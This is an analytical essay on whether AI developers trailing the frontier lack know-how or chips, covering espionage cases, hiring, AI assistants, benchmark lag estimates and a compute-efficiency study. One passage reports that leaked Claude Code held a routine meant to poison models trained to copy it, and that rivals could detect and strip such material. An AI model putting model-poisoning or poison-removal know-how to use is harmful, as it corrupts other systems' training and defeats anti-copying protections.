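The law treats files and skill differently. An employee who copies source code may go to prison, but one who has become good at fixing training runs can generally take that skill to a competitor. Ding made the same distinction in 2022, when a Chinese business partner asked him to tell his staff about Google's internal library. He replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job." He overstated this, because the law can still protect a secret that someone has memorised. But a leading company can do little in court to keep its tacit knowledge, and mostly has to persuade its staff to stay.

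### Exposed code and a breached supplier

At the end of March 2026, the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code became public. Lohn told Congress's commission that Chinese readers would have noticed a routine in the code meant to poison models that try to copy Anthropic's product. This routine is the simplest kind of hidden method, because a rival that knows about it can look for the poisoned material and remove it.

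The rest of the code is probably less helpful for training. Claude Code is the program around the model, not the code that trains it. A competitor could learn from its source how Anthropic manages long tasks and connects the model to tools. But rivals could already run the program and train their own agents in it, as DeepSeek did. Nobody has shown that a competitor's model became more capable because of the exposure.

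A reported 2026 breach at Mercor, which sells training environments, could matter more if the thieves got tasks and graders. A supplier may also hold material from several customers, so one break-in could reveal what more than one leading AI developer is training its models to do. But there is no public evidence that a rival has trained a better model with anything taken from Mercor.

Successful espionage might never become public. In 2024 Situational Awareness quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. He gave no evidence. If he was right, Chinese developers have had these files for more than two years and still trail the leaders by months, which would mean that the files lack something important or that the developers lack the chips to use them.

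### Hiring the people

Companies will pay a great deal for people whose written work they already have. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer, who had left in 2021, and licensed his start-up's technology. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece in the Stanford Review, points out that Google already owned most of his research and concludes that it was paying for Shazeer and his skills. That conclusion is a little too simple given the licence, but the price is hard to explain without him.

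Meta tried this on a larger scale in the summer of 2025, when it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new group led by Alexandr Wang. Axios reported on the group's first model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, in April 2026. Meta now ranks above every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index but below Anthropic. The recruits were supposed to leave their files behind, so this is some evidence that people can carry know-how without documents. But Meta already had enormous clusters and engineers who knew how to run them, which may also explain part of the result.

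People have moved to China too. According to the Stanford Review article, many of China's leading AI researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT or Carnegie Mellon and took "the tacit art of doing research" home. Lohn says the Chinese government has recruited researchers with rewards and coercion, and that American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped it. But someone who learned to do research at Stanford hasn't necessarily seen how a leading company trains its models. A few people with that experience have joined Chinese companies, including Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to either company's later progress.

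One recruit may not bring much, because each engineer on a large project knows only part of it. Suppose a training run depends on 20 separate skills and each engineer has four of them, or 20%. If a follower hires n engineers at random, the share of the skills it gets is on average about:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

One recruit brings 20% of the skills, five bring 67% and ten bring 89%. An employer would do better by choosing people with different skills, but only if it knows which skills it lacks. Even with every skill covered, the recruits may have relied on programs and colleagues that their new employer doesn't have. The company that worried about whether Google's employees would adapt seems to have had this problem in mind.

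If the missing knowledge is a short secret, one recruit may be enough to supply it. An engineer who remembers a secret that fits in Amodei's "few lines of code" could be more useful to a capable rival than ten who are good at keeping clusters running.

Stolen files and recruits are more useful together, because files record thousands of settings that a recruit can't remember, and a recruit can answer questions about the files. Even with Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet team had to repeat the American calculations.

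### AI assistants in place of experienced staff

Instead of asking the people who wrote the files, a thief might now ask an AI model. At about 500 tokens per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to 7 million tokens, which would cost $56 to read once at the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. The model could then explain the design, find contradictions between documents, and rewrite code for different chips.

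A thief could only guess at what nobody had written down. This may become less of an obstacle as companies record more for their AI agents. Lohn describes "memory palaces," organised archives that keep every interaction word for word. If engineers discuss a failing training run with an assistant and the company keeps the conversation, a thief could read why they decided to wait or to go back to an earlier checkpoint, reasoning that ordinary training code rarely contains.

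The evidence on whether assistants can replace practitioners is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much Claude can speed up training code, and said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A thief moving a stolen program to new hardware would need to do similar work to speeding up code. This work suits an AI agent because it can check whether the program gives the right result and measure how fast it runs. But these are Anthropic's own figures, and its experienced engineers can choose the tasks and reject bad work. A thief with such engineers would need the assistant less.

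Judging research seems to be harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Still, the agents fell short at deciding what is worth doing and whether a result can be trusted, the part of the work that most resembles tacit knowledge.

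An AI assistant can probably do the work of some of the engineers a thief lacks, especially adapting and testing code, but it is a poorer substitute for someone who knows which of the stolen methods matter.

Leaders may also have better assistants than followers do. They can use their own models before anyone else, as Anthropic could with Mythos. Suppose a follower has 12 months of work to do to reach the leader's present level. To use invented numbers, its assistant makes its staff 1.5 times as productive, while the leader's assistant makes the leader's staff twice as productive. The follower then needs 8 months:

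12 / 1.5 = 8 months

During that time the leader does the equivalent of 16 months of unassisted work:

8 × 2 = 16 months

Without assistants, the follower would have needed 12 months to reach the old target, and the leader would have done 12 months of work in that time. With weaker assistants than the leader's, the follower gets there four months sooner but then has more left to catch up on. With equally good assistants, it would need 6 months, and the leader would again do 12 months' worth of work in that time.

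In Aschenbrenner's worst case, a thief steals the weights of a model that can do AI research. That would remove this disadvantage, because the thief could use the same model as the leader to help with research. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of it, and the leader would probably have more chips.

### What would settle the question

The experts in Ding's trial disagreed about whether the files save a great deal of design work, which a court could have tested. It could have given the 105 documents, under seal, to engineers who had never worked at Google and asked them to build the software for a cluster of a few hundred chips. A second team of equal experience would have attempted the same task with only published papers, such as those from Meta and ByteDance. If the first team finished in half the time, the prosecution would have been right, but if both took equally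 long, Novak's doubts would look justified.

A third team could get the documents and a former Google engineer, and a fourth could get the documents and the best available AI assistant. The difference in time between the first and third teams would measure how much a practitioner adds to the files, and the fourth team's time would show how much of that difference an assistant can close. Some problems appear only on much larger clusters, so the test would probably understate the value of experience. Simulating a bigger cluster on ordinary processors, as Meta does, could partly correct this at little extra cost.

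## Whether followers lag for want of know-how or of chips

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by three to eight months. A shortage of either know-how or chips could produce a lag of that length. Distinguishing the two causes requires knowing what the lag measures and how well each company uses the chips it has.

### How long the lag is

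Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*, and in May 2026 its estimate was four months. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch AI gives a longer lag for Chinese models as a group. Since 2023 they have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

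CAISI (2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it put about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them weren't public. On one of these, PortBench, which involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%. The choice of tests can therefore change the estimated lag by about six months.

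CAISI compares models much as an examiner compares students who have answered questions of different difficulty. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results and reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of about 14:

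10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The measured lag varies with the test, even for a single model. CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, but similar in cyber skill to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

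The official evidence on Moonshot's models is thinner. In November 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyberattacks and gave no overall lag. In October SCSP compared the two countries' models on Epoch's index, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points are worth about four months:

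5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

### What release dates leave out

Converting points to months assumes steady progress, but scores jump when companies release new models. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if compared with GPT-5. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through each side's results and compare the lines.

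The same problem may explain why Epoch's May estimate gives an average lag of four months but an average gap of 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. A follower is usually closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, and it falls further behind until its next release. Kimi K3, for example, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

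Release dates also don't show when a company finished its model. If a leader keeps a model private for three months and a follower releases its own at once, a four-month lag between releases is a seven-month lag between finished models. A follower that matches a four-month-old model may still be well short of the newest one. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

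Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate based on LiveBench, a benchmark where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May. These figures suggest that the followers gained ground on this benchmark, but a 3% gap could mean a lag of one month or six, depending on how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

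None of these estimates controls for compute, so they can't show whether a follower trails because it has fewer chips or because it uses them less well.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores are from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, their equation is:

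ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period term captures how much methods improved for everybody over time. The company term captures how much better one company's models do than a small developer's with the same compute in the same period. The model term is whatever remains. The estimate of b is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds of a right answer.

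Across all 809 models, compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores and the company about 14%. Nearly half falls under the term for individual models. The paper's summary puts the company's share at 14 to 18%, but it reaches 34% in one of the smaller groups the paper analyses.

The more widely quoted finding is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from breaking down the scores of the best models instead of comparing all of them. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's figures, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them, which should have added 2.9:

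0.789 × log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 2.9

Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After allowing for compute and release period, a model near the top of its company's range (the 90th percentile) used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom (the 10th). This suggests that know-how is not simply something a company has or lacks. But the sample exaggerates the spread, because most of the models are variants made by retraining a smaller number of base models, often for a special purpose.

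Mertens and colleagues offer some support for both explanations, chips and know-how. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute, but also that some methods stay inside companies, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

### A leader and a follower

An invented case shows how the equation divides a gap between the two causes. The leader's model scores 80% and the follower's 70%, and the follower used a tenth of the compute. The gap in log-odds is:

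ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54

The difference in compute should have produced a gap of 0.79. An equally skilled follower would have scored only about 64%, so this one must use its compute better than the leader does:

10^((0.79 − 0.54) / 0.79) ≈ 2.1

The follower is about twice as compute-efficient as the leader and trails only because it has fewer chips. Someone who saw just the two scores might conclude that the follower lacked know-how.

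This result depends heavily on b, and the study's estimates of b differ between groups of models:

| Models used to estimate b | b | Follower's efficiency compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 2.1 times |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.5 times |
| The larger half of those 122 | 0.47 | 0.7 times |

With the last estimate, compute accounts for most of the gap, but the follower is also less efficient than the leader. The estimate for large models may be the most relevant because they most resemble frontier models, but it is based on only 61 models.

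### How far to trust the study

The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten, including o1, compute mattered less at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. They repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems and got broadly similar results. Neither test involves agentic work, where followers' lags have been less regular.

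The study also can't measure the know-how of the companies that matter most here. It estimates OpenAI's compute efficiency at about ten times a small developer's, but the sample includes few OpenAI models, and the 95% margin of error runs from a fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain.

The compute figures for large closed models are estimates made by people outside the companies. The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model that was unusually expensive to train. If GPT-4.5's true figure were ten times lower, compute would have added 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and the model would look much less wasteful.

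There seems to be a more serious problem with DeepSeek-V3, which the study puts at 10^25.8 operations. The study's rule is six operations per parameter per token, and it gives that result if one counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters:

6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

But V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the real figure is about 18 times lower:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

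The study ranks DeepSeek as the least efficient major developer, only 2.3 times as efficient as a small one. This way of counting may largely explain the low ranking.

It also weakens the finding about the frontier. To check their results, Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose compute outsiders had estimated, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model. Its score of 73% is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2's, and they attribute 1.5 of that to compute. With the lower compute figure for V3, that contribution would fall to about 0.5. This correction is rough, because other mixture-of-experts models may need it too, which would change b. Even so, I wouldn't rely on the 80 to 90% figure when judging Chinese followers, since several of them build such models.

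The company term also includes help from "teacher models", which Mertens and colleagues list alongside good data and engineering. A follower that distils a leader's model would therefore look highly skilled. Among the major developers' models, the smallest to reach 15% on the exam was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute of the first one to do so. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The study's compute figure for Minitron is too small to include the larger model's training, so some of the apparent saving is compute that Nvidia had already used.

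### Chips that go into learning

Even with perfect data, the equation couldn't fully separate the two causes, because companies use chips to acquire know-how. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, are both short of compute, but Epoch AI found that they still use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. If they already had the leaders' methods, they would presumably use more of their chips to train a bigger final model.

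Suppose a leader tests 600 ideas in a year, and a follower with a tenth of the chips tests 60. One idea in ten works, and each success makes training 2% more efficient. If the two companies begin with equal know-how, their gains over the year are:

leader: 1.02⁶⁰ ≈ 3.3
follower: 1.02⁶ ≈ 1.13

The leader ends the year 2.9 times as efficient as the follower. An analyst using the equation would put that difference in the company term and attribute it to know-how, although a shortage of chips caused all of it. If the follower could copy half of the leader's 60 successes, the leader's advantage would shrink to 1.6 times. So a lack of chips matters more when methods stay secret, because the follower has to run the experiments itself.

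A lack of engineers who can keep a cluster running can also look like a lack of chips in the study's figures, because the study counts only the operations that go into a finished training run. A company whose cluster keeps stopping completes fewer of these operations, so it trains a smaller model or uses less data, even if it has enough chips.

Part of the chip shortage comes from a lack of know-how in making chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Fewer than half of the chips from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, reportedly work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. That gap is partly due to export controls on chipmaking machines, not only to a lack of skill. Huawei's programming tools are also newer than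 Nvidia's and crash more often, and the company has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move training code to its chips.

### Companies that had the chips

American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, so an American follower that still lags is probably missing something else.

Meta is the clearest case of a company that lagged despite having chips. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, found that Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B in July 2024. Meta had around 100,000 chips for Llama 4, but the models it released in April 2025 disappointed many developers, and it reportedly discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth.

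The researchers Meta hired from its rivals that summer produced Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, one point below GPT-5.4 from a month earlier. Meta had plenty of chips before and after the hiring, so the new researchers may well explain the result. But Meta also kept buying chips and had another year to learn from its rivals, so this evidence is only suggestive.

xAI started in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored 147.4, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. This was a remarkably fast start for a new company, and it seems to have relied on very large amounts of compute. These are Epoch AI's figures:

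| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with less than a seventh of the compute. Five months after Grok 4, a DeepSeek model came within a point of Grok 4's score with less than a hundredth of its compute. If compute efficiency triples each year, five months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap, so the exact ratios mean little. But even if Grok 4's compute estimate were ten times too high, DeepSeek would still have used only about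 a twelfth as much.

xAI apparently made up for missing know-how with chips, while DeepSeek made up for missing chips with know-how, perhaps including some it took from other companies' outputs. Either can replace part of the other, which is why neither shortage has kept a determined follower more than several months behind. A company that wants to lead probably needs both, and GPT-5 in the table is an example of what a company can do with both. As Ho argues, efficiency alone is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

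One weakness of the comparison is that Meta and xAI are famous and rich, while a company that bought a few thousand chips and failed wouldn't appear in Epoch's table.

### Whether the gap is widening

Tang Jie, who helps run Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening." He has some reason to say so because Zhipu needs more compute, but he also has a reason to say the opposite because he has to attract investors and customers.

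For most of 2025 the index supports him. SCSP, reading values off an Epoch chart, puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when DeepSeek released R1), and 9 that November. The 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 suggests that it had narrowed again by the summer of 2026. Each figure describes a single moment, and a release on either side can change the gap within weeks. SCSP also warns that a narrowing gap doesn't show what caused it to narrow.

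In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. The guess is hard to check because the available data cover training compute better than total compute. If the guess is right, the capability gap should grow as American companies open data centres with millions of chips, unless Chinese companies can rent or smuggle enough chips to keep pace.

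By late November 2026 Tom's Hardware was warning that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. It blamed export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation. Because these factors act together, a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't show how much a shortage of chips contributed.

### What more chips would reveal

A large increase in one follower's chips would be the most informative event. This could happen if a Chinese company rented a big cluster abroad or the United States relaxed its export rules. Before its next large run, the company could use its smaller models to predict the score the extra compute should produce. This would be better than using the MIT study's b, because every company's models improve with compute at a different rate.

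If the invented follower that scores 70% also finds a b of 0.79 in its own smaller runs, its next model should score about 84% with ten times the compute and no new methods. If it does, a lack of chips was holding the company back. If it scores only 75%, about a third of the expected gain, the company's engineers probably don't yet know how to train at that size. If later runs reached 84% within a few months, the know-how problem would have been much smaller than if they took two years.

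In the reverse case, a follower would hire a dozen experienced people from a leader and keep the same number of chips. If its models then improved much faster than those of similar companies, the new hires must have brought something the company couldn't get from papers or model outputs. Comparing the company with other followers would help in both cases, because everybody's models improve over time.

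Outsiders could learn a good deal from either event if the company published, for each model, the compute used for experiments, the compute used for the final run, and the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work. An analyst could then at least avoid mistaking a badly run cluster for a small one, or a lack of experiments for a lack of talent.
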